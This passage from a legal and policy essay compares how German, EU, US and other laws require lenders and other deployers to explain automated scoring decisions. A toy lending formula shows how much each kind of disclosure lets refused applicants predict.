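Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule", under which courts assume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal followed soon after it. Hubrig also objects that people now get an explanation only after they have suffered a disadvantage. This seriously limits how much the right helps with prediction. Someone who plans to apply for a loan next year, and wants to know whether to pay off a credit card first, has no right under this ruling to an explanation of how the bureau would treat the change until they have been refused.

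Where the right does exist, the Federal Court considered the 2023 letter inadequate. SCHUFA had listed the types of data and rated each on a scale from "++" down to minus signs. It must also explain the criteria behind those ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other, and anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. Following the Court of Justice, the Federal Court did not require a complex formula or a description of every step. It rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy.

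In 2026, the same court expects SCHUFA to explain the weighting to people whom a score has harmed, which is a considerable change from its position in 2014. Under the previous data protection law, it had treated the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the method of forming comparison groups as trade secrets that took priority over the public's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025).

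Press reports disagreed about who had won. *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (taz, 2026) said in its headline that SCHUFA must become more transparent, while *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the court had decided in favour of the "data collectors". Both are partly right. SCHUFA won its appeal, and none of the four claimants has yet obtained the explanation they sued for. But the court lowered the burden of proof for later claimants and set a standard that SCHUFA's letter failed to meet.

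The ruling concerns SCHUFA's old scores. The bureau intends to replace them completely by the end of 2028 with the new points score, about which vzbv has collected complaints. The court's interpretation of the GDPR does not depend on which score a bureau uses.

The Federal Court also held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. A borrower may therefore learn how SCHUFA weighted a missed payment without learning how well its scores predict who repays. The missing information matters little for predicting an automated decision, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to argue that the score is unjustified.

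### New credit rules since 20 November 2026

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive puts a separate duty on lenders whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender can't avoid this duty by having an employee sign off on the result. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

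This helps with the problem of the missing pass mark. A refused borrower in Germany can now ask the bureau how it arrived at the score and ask the lender how the score affected the application. If both answer fully, the borrower may learn that the score was 40 and that the lender required 60. Unlike the right the Federal Court described, Article 18(8) doesn't depend on a refusal, so accepted borrowers can ask too. But it covers only consumer credit, so it probably wouldn't help CK, who wanted a phone contract.

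Like the GDPR, the directive doesn't mention altered cases. An explanation of the processing's "effects on the decision" could be as short as "Your score was too low, so we refused you", as Górski's criticism of these words suggests. A court could interpret the directive in line with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and treat a statement about variation as a good way to comply, though not the only one.

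Germany's new rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on the same day. It stems from the GDPR exception for automated decisions authorised by national law, which requires that law to protect the people affected. A first draft from February 2024 would have required those who calculate scores to disclose the data they used, the weighting of the criteria and the recipients of the scores. The draft shows that German legislators, like the Dresden court, thought of transparency mainly in terms of weights, but it lapsed, so its wording does not establish the exact duties now in force.

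The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would have more effect on when firms may automate decisions than on what they must explain.

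A proposed change to the right of access could matter more for prediction. It would let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A firm might argue that someone who only wants to know how to get a better score is abusing the right in this way. The changes to the right of access were still under discussion in March 2026, according to a newsletter by the law firm Loschelder (2026).

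### Weighting compared with variation

German law has moved towards disclosing weights, while the Court of Justice suggested describing variations. The toy lender shows how differently the two work.

The applicant's income added 38 points, the credit history added 12, and the missed payment subtracted 10. Ignoring the minus sign, the total is 60 (which matches the pass mark only by coincidence). The lender could write, "Income counted for 63 percent of your assessment, credit history for 20 percent and missed payments for 17 percent." A variation statement might instead read, "You would have needed an income of at least 58,000."

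The table shows how many of the six altered cases from the first section a careful reader could predict with certainty. The cases are no missed payment, an income of 48,000, both of these changes together, an income of 58,000, sixteen years of credit history, and an income of 58,000 with two missed payments. The reader knows that the lender adds up points and knows which facts count for and against an applicant.

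| What the lender discloses | Altered cases settled, out of six |
|---|---|
| The three weights | 0 |
| The income needed, other facts unchanged | 3 |
| The income needed, the years of credit history needed, and that a clean payment record alone would not have been enough | 5 |
| The three weights and the income needed | 6 |

The weights let an applicant compare the effects of different changes. If 38,000 euros of income counted for 63 percent and one missed payment for 17 percent, clearing the missed payment would help about as much as a 10,000-euro raise. But the weights don't show how far the applicant was from approval, so the applicant can't tell whether either change would be enough.

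The income figure locates one point on the decision boundary. It shows that 48,000 is too little, that 58,000 is enough, and that 58,000 is too little with a second missed payment. It doesn't show what a clean record or a longer history would do. Adding statements about the other two facts leaves only the combined case unresolved, an income of 48,000 with no missed payment. To predict that case, the reader needs to know how much of one fact makes up for another, which the weights show. If the lender simply adds up points, the weights and one point on the boundary give the whole rule.

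"Weighting" is also ambiguous and could mislead people. The percentages above describe one applicant, but a lender could equally report how much each factor matters on average across all its applicants. If nearly all applicants have a clean record, missed payments account for very few of the differences between them, and the average weight of missed payments might be 2 percent. The applicant would conclude that the missed payment hardly mattered, although it counted against them as much as having 10,000 euros less income would. The Federal Court's requirement that SCHUFA explain how it weights types of data against each other could fit either reading.

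The case for variation is stronger when the software is more complicated. A lender can change one fact and run the software again to see the effect, however the software works. But a single weight for missed payments exists only if the software treats a missed payment the same way in every file.

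## What US credit law requires lenders to say

A US lender that refuses an application has to name the factors that counted most against the applicant. It doesn't have to disclose their weights or say how other facts would have changed the result. The duty to name these factors covers many more credit decisions than the GDPR's duty does, because it applies whether an employee or a computer refused the loan, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive.

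### The two statutes

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). When the Act took effect in October 1975, it banned discrimination only by sex or marital status. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and added the duty to give reasons to the same section. The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the CFPB now maintains along with an official commentary.

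The duty applies when a lender takes *adverse action*, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can give its reasons with the decision or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies to lenders, employers and insurers when they act at least partly on information in a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

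### Why Congress wanted reasons

The Senate report on the 1976 amendments gave two main purposes for the notices. The first was to prevent discrimination, since lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain themselves. The second was to educate refused applicants, who would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example that they had moved to the area too recently, had just changed jobs or already had too much debt. The Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook quotes the passage in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

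One aim of the law was to help applicants succeed later, at least indirectly. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) interprets the law's educational purpose this way, saying that people who know the reasons for a lender's decision can try to improve their credit status. They can also correct a mistake if the lender relied on wrong or incomplete information.

But applicants can learn from the Senate report's examples only what to improve, not how much improvement would be enough. Someone who learns that they moved to the area too recently can predict that waiting will help, but not whether they need to wait one year or five. In 2020 the CFPB held an event to find better electronic notices. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, participants suggested telling applicants how to improve their chances of approval in future, so notices probably weren't already doing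 this.

### What the notice must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to be "specific" and to give the principal reasons for the adverse action. It isn't enough for the lender to cite its internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to its report, the Senate committee wanted to end such answers, from which applicants learn only that they don't meet a lender's standards.

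The toy lender therefore can't comply by saying only "You did not reach the required score." Saying "You scored 40 and needed 60" wouldn't comply either, because it still doesn't mention income, missed payments or credit history. But an applicant could learn from the numbers how far they were from the decision boundary, which is very useful and missing from the principal reasons. A lender may include the numbers alongside its reasons, but Regulation B doesn't require it to.

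The official commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers a list of more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give only factors it actually considered or scored, and it can't omit one that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see the connection with creditworthiness. The commentary's example of such a factor is "age of automobile".

A lender can name a factor without saying how or why it counted, so applicants get less information than the Senate report promised. One of the report's examples of a useful reason was "short residence in the area", but the commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" instead. Most applicants could guess that longer is better, but "number of credit cards" would be harder to interpret because it could mean too many or too few.

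The commentary also covers lenders that decide in two stages, first with a scoring system and then with an employee's assessment. If the applicant fails the first stage, the reasons must come from the scoring system. An applicant who then improves their score may pass the first stage but fail the second, for reasons that the first notice correctly left out because the earlier application never reached that stage.

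### How a lender picks the reasons

Every factor adds to or subtracts from a score, so the lender needs a way to decide which factors count as reasons for a refusal. The commentary accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant with an average, one factor at a time:

shortfall on a factor = average points for that factor in the comparison group − the applicant's points for it

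The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of a comparison group. Depending on which of two methods the lender uses, that group is either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose the toy lender compares the applicant with all its applicants. On average they have an income of 50,000 euros, ten years of credit history and, after rounding, no missed payments. An applicant with exactly these facts would score 70 points, comfortably above the pass mark of 60. The refused applicant has an income of 38,000, one missed payment and six years of history, so the shortfalls are 12 points for income, 10 for missed payments and 8 for credit history. The lender could send this notice:

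"We were unable to approve your application. The principal reasons were income, missed payments and length of credit history."

This notice lists every factor in the formula. The applicant would naturally try to bring one or more of them up to the average. The table shows what would happen.

| Factors that now match the average | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 52 | Refused |
| Missed payments | 50 | Refused |
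| Credit history | 48 | Refused |
| Income and missed payments | 62 | Approved |
| Income and credit history | 60 | Approved |
| Missed payments and credit history | 58 | Refused |
| All three | 70 | Approved |

No single improvement is enough for approval, and two are enough only if one of them is income. The applicant cannot tell this from the notice. A reader who assumes that removing any one of the reasons will bring approval predicts only three of the seven cases correctly. A reader who assumes that all three have to improve predicts five correctly but would wait years longer than necessary.

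If the notice also showed that the applicant was 20 points short and listed the three shortfalls, the applicant could predict all seven cases by addition. The lender already has these numbers, because it used the shortfalls to pick the reasons, but under Regulation B it can leave them out.

Even with the notice, the careful reader from the earlier comparison of weights with variations still can't predict any of the six altered cases with certainty. The same three factors could appear in a notice to someone with an income of 49,000 euros, one missed payment and nine years of history, who has 57 points and needs a raise of only 3,000 euros. The first applicant would need a raise of 20,000 euros.

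The choice of comparison group can also change the reasons a lender gives. Suppose applicants at or just above 60 points have, on average, an income of 41,000 euros, no missed payments and ten years of credit history. Compared with them, the refused applicant falls short by 3 points for income, 10 for missed payments and 8 for credit history. A lender that lists the two largest shortfalls would name missed payments and credit history, but it would name income and missed payments if it used the average of all applicants.

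Both lists follow methods that the commentary accepts, but following their advice can produce different results. An applicant who matches the average on both factors in the first list reaches 58 points and is refused again, while one who does the same with the second list reaches 62 and gets the loan. In this example, the comparison with borderline applicants gives worse advice, even though it uses people much closer to the decision boundary.

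Both methods can also leave out a change that would bring approval. An applicant with an income of 55,000 euros, two missed payments and six years of history scores 47. Their income is above the average for all applicants, so the notice doesn't list it. But a 13,000-euro raise would bring their score to 60, enough for approval. An applicant who reads the notice as a list of everything worth improving would overlook this.

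These omissions don't make the notice false. Shortfalls show where an applicant looks weak compared with other people, which makes them fairly well suited to exposing discrimination. But to plan, an applicant needs a comparison with the pass mark, and neither method provides one.

### What the credit score adds

Section 615 of the FCRA requires a lender to give the applicant any numerical credit score it used in taking adverse action, as BankersOnline's *Sec. 615. Requirements on users of consumer reports* shows. The lender must also disclose related information, including the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. The Federal Reserve Board's 2011 rule *Equal Credit Opportunity* updated Regulation B's sample notices so that lenders could combine these disclosures with the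 reasons that ECOA requires.

People can use the score to see where they stand on the bureau's scale and follow it over time. But the FCRA doesn't require the lender to reveal the lowest score it would have accepted, which is also missing when SCHUFA explains a score.

A combined notice can also contain two lists that look alike, one of the key factors behind the score and one of the principal reasons for the refusal. Because the lists explain different things, the commentary doesn't let a lender use the key factors in place of the principal reasons.

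Suppose that, for the toy lender, a credit bureau calculates the points for missed payments and credit history, and the lender adds the points for income itself. The key factors would be missed payments and credit history, because the bureau's score doesn't include income. An applicant who improved only these two to the average for all applicants would again get 58 points and be refused. The lender's own reasons have to include income, which had the largest shortfall.

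### Complex algorithms

The commentary's two methods work well when each factor has its own points. They are harder to apply to a machine learning model in which a missed payment might matter a lot at one income and little at another. In 2020 the CFPB suggested informally that Regulation B was flexible enough for such models. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB reasoned that a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the applicant or how it relates to creditworthiness, and can give reasons that aren't on the sample forms.

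In May 2022 the CFPB concluded in Circular 2022-03 that ECOA and Regulation B don't permit a lender to use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. The CFPB also said that a lender's failure to understand its own software is not a defence.

For many lenders, the most promising way to comply is to use a method that explains the model's output after the fact. One common kind, *feature attribution*, gives each input a number for its share in a decision. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that such methods only approximate a model. The lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with the least interpretable models.

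CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately and specifically identify the real ones, and that overly broad or vague reasons did not comply. If the toy lender began to refuse people because of where they shopped, for instance, it couldn't tick a box about income as the closest match.

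Both circulars were about whether reasons are accurate and specific. A lender could fully comply with them and still send the three-factor notice above, because income, missed payments and credit history are the real reasons and the commentary allows it to leave out the amounts. The circulars would have helped applicants predict decisions mainly by stopping lenders from naming the wrong factors, which could lead applicants to improve something the software doesn't use.

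### What has changed since 2025

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) states that the agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. The agency was also cutting back enforcement, and it argued that firms had no strong reason to rely on generally non-binding documents. It said many of the documents went beyond the statutes, but did not single out either circular. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", so the CFPB could reissue the documents.

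The withdrawal did not repeal any part of the statutes, the regulation or the official commentary. The withdrawn documents were not regulations and did not carry the weight of law, as the trade association America's Credit Unions pointed out in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025).

| Rule | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A lender must give specific reasons | ECOA | In force |
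| The reasons must be the principal ones, and missing a qualifying score is not enough | Regulation B, section 1002.9 | In force |
| Reasons must match the factors actually scored, but need not say how or why they counted | Official commentary | In force |
| Ticking the closest box is not enough if it is not the real reason | Regulation B, Appendix C | In force |
| A lender must disclose the credit score it used and the score's key factors | FCRA | In force |
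| A complex model is no excuse for missing or inaccurate reasons | Circular 2022-03 | CFPB withdrew it in 2025 |
| Lenders using AI may not rely on sample reasons that are inaccurate or too vague | Circular 2023-03 | CFPB withdrew it in 2025 |

The conclusions of the two circulars still follow fairly directly from the rules that remain. Under ECOA, a statement of reasons is sufficient only if it contains the specific reasons, with no exception for lenders that can't work them out. A lender with an opaque model could now argue otherwise without having to rebut an official document, but it would still need to explain to a court how an inaccurate list can contain the specific reasons for a refusal.

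Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. The CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance. It pointed to other enforcers with overlapping responsibilities, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the states. Applicants can also sue lenders.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the National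 Consumer Law Center, strongly criticises the rule but confirms that it did not change section 1002.9, which covers adverse action notices. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule.

Even so, the change affects what applicants can do with a notice. Suppose a lender gives "postcode" as a principal reason, and its use of postcodes leads it to refuse far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the old regulation, this could have been unlawful even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, unless it had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Regulation B now treats the practice as discrimination only if the lender intended to discriminate. According to NCLC, applicants can still challenge such effects under the Fair Housing Act if the loan is a mortgage, and under some state laws if it isn't. They could also ask a court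 to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

Under a separate rule of 1 May 2026, lenders reporting data on small-business loans no longer have to include their reasons for refusing an application (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Refused businesses keep their right to a statement of reasons, but regulators and researchers will find it harder to compare reasons across lenders.

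## What newer laws on automated decisions require

The newest laws on automated decisions cover cases that older ones miss, such as a Colorado landlord's use of tenant-scoring software, or a decision in the EU that an employee makes based on an AI system's advice. They mostly require firms to explain what part the software played. None of the laws below requires a firm to state how different facts would have changed the decision, although draft rules in Colorado come close in one situation.

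A lender may have to publish a general description of its system ("We use software to assess income and payment history") and explain individual decisions to the people it refuses. It may also have to assess, in a document applicants never see, whether the system is accurate or discriminates. A law can set detailed requirements for these assessments and still entitle a refused applicant to only a sentence or two of explanation.

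### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the *provider* of an AI system is the body that makes it, and the *deployer* is the body that uses it. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, which reproduces the current text).

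The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems used in recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, welfare benefits, policing and asylum. Article 86 excludes only the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, such as systems that help run the electricity supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording refers to what the person considers, they apparently don't have to prove the harm first.

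Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an output, which is much broader than the GDPR's wording, "solely" on automated processing. If an employee of the Austrian phone company had weighed CK's credit assessment against other information before refusing her, the GDPR right probably wouldn't have applied, and the EU's new consumer credit rules don't cover phone contracts. Article 86 could cover such a case.

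But a phone company that buys credit assessments could argue that the credit bureau is the deployer, since the bureau runs the system. The bureau could then argue that it made no decision, as SCHUFA argued under the GDPR.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused borrower will usually rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit directive instead. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, shortly before the Act's adoption, the article's added value is questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but the new right could still be useful. The Court of Justice has since found that the GDPR does contain such a right. Article 86 will probably matter most for mixed decisions like the one imagined for CK.

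Suppose the toy lender's software is an AI system that makes a recommendation to an employee. The lender might write:

"An AI system scored your application and recommended refusal. An employee reviewed the recommendation and agreed. The main elements of the decision were your income, your payment record and the length of your credit history."

The letter states the system's role and names the elements of the decision. A court might want more, but the law's wording doesn't clearly require the weights or the pass mark. A careful reader of the letter couldn't predict any of the six altered cases with certainty, and the same is true of the US notice.

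Mixed decisions, in which an employee acts on a software recommendation, are also harder to explain in a way that helps people predict outcomes. A lender can rerun its software with an income of 58,000 euros, but it can't test the employee's decision the same way. It could truthfully tell an applicant that the system would have recommended approval at that income, and still mislead them if the employee would have refused anyway.

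The European consumer organisation BEUC wants courts to read Article 86 generously. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC says an adequate explanation includes the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how it used them to reach the outcome. BEUC wants people to be able to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. Explaining how the system used the data might well reveal how much each piece of data counted, which would also help people predict the outcome of altered cases, though this would be a side effect.

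### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed some of the Act's requirements. The obligations on Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponed obligations are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

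The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, doesn't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. On a literal reading of the timetable, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

In practice, Article 86 probably doesn't cover any systems until 2 December 2027. It applies to systems that are both "high-risk" and listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is postponed until that date. A claimant could argue that being listed is enough because Article 86 refers directly to the annex. That reading is possible, but it makes the word "high-risk" almost redundant. A deployer who received a request today might also lack the information to answer it, because the provider's duty to supply information about the system starts only in December 2027.

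Many older systems may remain exempt even then. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. Later decisions ought to be easier to predict because the system would be fairly stable, but customers would have no explanation to base their predictions on.

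### Colorado's statute

Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies when software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The bill has large exceptions. Most health-care bodies covered by federal privacy law are exempt except when acting as employers, and insurers that follow Colorado's separate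 rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

A deployer must tell people about such software before using it, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and offer a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

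Suppose a Colorado landlord screens tenants with the toy lender's formula, in dollars instead of euros. The landlord could write, "We refused your application to rent the apartment. Software scored your application, and we relied on the score." An applicant who asks for more would learn that the software used income, payment records and credit history, and where the data came from. The applicant wouldn't learn how the formula combines these inputs, or even which of them counted against the application.

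SB 26-189 requires less disclosure of reasons than SB 24-205, the law it replaced. SB 24-205 would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. SB 26-189 mentions "principal factors" only when it defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the statute doesn't entitle the person who asks for the review to that information, so that person has to contest the output without knowing what it was based on.

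The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the applicant can have the record corrected, but can't demand that the landlord change the score from 40 to 50. To get a new decision, the applicant has to request human review and reconsideration, and the landlord must offer these only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

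One modest provision could help people predict the decisions of an updated system. Developers must tell deployers about updates likely to affect the software's outputs, and people who receive an adverse outcome can ask for the version number. An applicant whom the landlord refuses under version 3 and again under version 4 could learn that the first explanation may have been out of date by the second application. But they would learn this only after the second refusal, because the statute doesn't require anyone to tell applicants about updates between applications.

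Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the statute creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### Colorado's draft rules

The statute leaves much of the detail to rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. A first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on 11 August. It would restore the requirement that deployers give the principal reasons for a decision, and they would have to state those reasons accurately and specifically. If a score was among the reasons, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it.

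A deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for the software's influence would also violate the draft, even if the model is too complex to explain. The CFPB took a similar position on credit in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The draft would extend that approach to landlords, employers and schools. It would change less for loans, because a creditor that sends the federal notice would only have to add information about the software, the data and the applicant's rights, not send a second set of reasons.

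The provision most useful for prediction requires the deployer to disclose any fact about a person that led to automatic refusal under the deployer's standards. In one sample notice, an organisation that helps people buy homes tells an applicant that "your income is above the program limit of $75,000". Anyone with an income above $75,000 can therefore expect a refusal, whatever else is in their file. Someone below the limit won't be refused for that reason, but could still be refused for another.

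Other examples in the same draft show that a deployer can comply without revealing the limit. A notice would comply if it stated that an applicant's credit score of 580 was an automatic-denial factor. A reader would correctly predict refusal at 580 but not know whether to aim for 600 or 700. Similarly, a notice could name a felony conviction from three years ago as the factor without saying whether it will still lead to refusal in five years.

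Under the earlier formula, the landlord's notice might now read, "We refused your application because of a risk score of 40, which reflects your income, your missed payment and the length of your credit history." This is clearly better than the statutory minimum, but the applicant still couldn't use it to predict the decision in any of the six altered cases.

The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who filed a comment on it, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that naming a category of data isn't the same as giving a reason. An applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the explanation states that the employer's records show four months of relevant experience and that twelve are required, the applicant can check the record or question the requirement. Thornhill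 wants people to be able to contest decisions, but this explanation would also let an applicant predict that eleven months would fall short. When a rule has a clear threshold, an explanation that states both the threshold and the person's value helps people contest decisions and predict them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects that the rules already go too far (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The revised draft would still require deployers to name their data sources and give people their scores on request. Crenshaw wants deployers to disclose only categories of data, partly because people could use scores to reverse-engineer a model.

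That is correct for a model as simple as the toy formula, and it takes very little information. Suppose three refused tenants compare their cases, knowing only that the software adds up points for income, missed payments and years of credit history.

| Tenant | Income | Missed payments | Years of history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $38,000 | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| Second | $40,000 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
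| Third | $45,000 | 0 | 5 | 55 |

The second and third tenants differ by $5,000 in income and 5 points in score, so each $1,000 adds one point. The second tenant's other 10 points come from five years of history, so each year adds 2. The first tenant's income and history add up to 50 points, so the missed payment must have taken off 10. The three tenants now have the whole formula, though they know only that the pass mark is above 55. With a large machine learning model, they would need far more scores, and probably a consumer organisation to collect them. Crenshaw describes combining scores in this way as a risk, but it gives tenants predictive information that no single notice contains.

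Crenshaw also objects to how the draft decides who is owed an explanation. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the software's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision agreed with it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar presumption about credit scores in the same month. Crenshaw argues that the draft's presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair in individual cases, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which only the deployer has.

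More important for prediction, Crenshaw also wants the Department to confirm that the law excludes tools applying fixed, human-set criteria, such as cut-off rules. The AI Act's preamble similarly excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a hand-written toy formula might fall outside both laws. Firms could explain such systems completely in a line or two, so excluding them would remove the cases in which an explanation could help people most. At the October hearing on the draft, consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules instead.

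### California

California's rules on automated decisions, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares with Colorado's, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's general privacy law and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits.

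California's rules also require that the software replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If a hiring manager reads a software score alongside interview notes, California's rules would probably not cover the decision, but Colorado's probably would.

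California requires much more than Colorado before the decision. A business must tell people, when it collects their data or earlier, which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the system produces, how the business uses it, and whether the output is the only factor in the decision. The notice must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out. Unlike a German borrower asking about a credit score, a Californian can therefore learn which kinds of information count before being refused. However, the notice describes the system in general, not how it applies to that person.

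Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. Zweifel-Keegan takes this to include the parameters and the output. How much this helps depends almost entirely on what "parameters" means. The toy applicant can work out the decision in all six altered cases if "parameters" means the weights and the lender includes the pass mark when explaining how it used the score, but in none of them if "parameters" means only the names of the inputs.

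People can also ask how the business will use the output in future decisions. The answer would help someone who wants to know whether an old score will count against them again, but the request doesn't cover what the system would produce from new facts.

California's privacy law gives people a general right to correct their data, but the state's rules on automated decisions don't mention it. Instead, they require a business to either let people opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including for some software that only assesses an applicant's ability to do a job or a course and works without unlawful discrimination. An explanation of the software does little to help someone who opts out predict the decision, because the software no longer makes it.

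### Australia, Spain and the United Kingdom

Australia's new law requires only a general description of automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also state which kinds of decisions the programs make alone and which kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. A refused applicant could learn from the policy that software was involved and that it used income data, but the new law doesn't require the organisation to explain that applicant's result.

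A 2021 amendment to Spain's Workers' Statute requires employers to inform works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, of the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This information also describes a system in general, but it could be far more useful for prediction than most explanations of single decisions. A works council that knows the rules for assigning shifts could tell an employee what would happen if they turned down weekend work. However, employees depend on the council to pass the information on, and applicants from outside the firm have no such go-between.

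After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR's wording on "meaningful information about the logic involved". Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed more decisions without meaningful human involvement. As safeguards, controllers must give people information about such decisions and let them state their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A duty to give "information about" a decision requires less than a duty to explain it. British courts may consider the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it doesn't bind them. Applicants in the UK therefore can't count on its standard for explaining the logic of a decision, let alone its suggestion about showing how different data would have changed the result.

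### Checks on accuracy

People who receive an explanation usually can't tell whether it misstates how the software works. Someone with access to the software could find out by running altered cases through it.

People who are required to assess an automated system could test its explanations against its behaviour. The AI Act will require public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score creditworthiness, to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. California requires risk assessments for software that makes significant decisions. Colorado's abandoned law would have required impact assessments, while its replacement requires firms to keep records for three years. These duties focus on the system's effects on people, and none requires the assessor to test the explanations. Regulators and courts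 can investigate an inaccurate explanation, usually after somebody complains.

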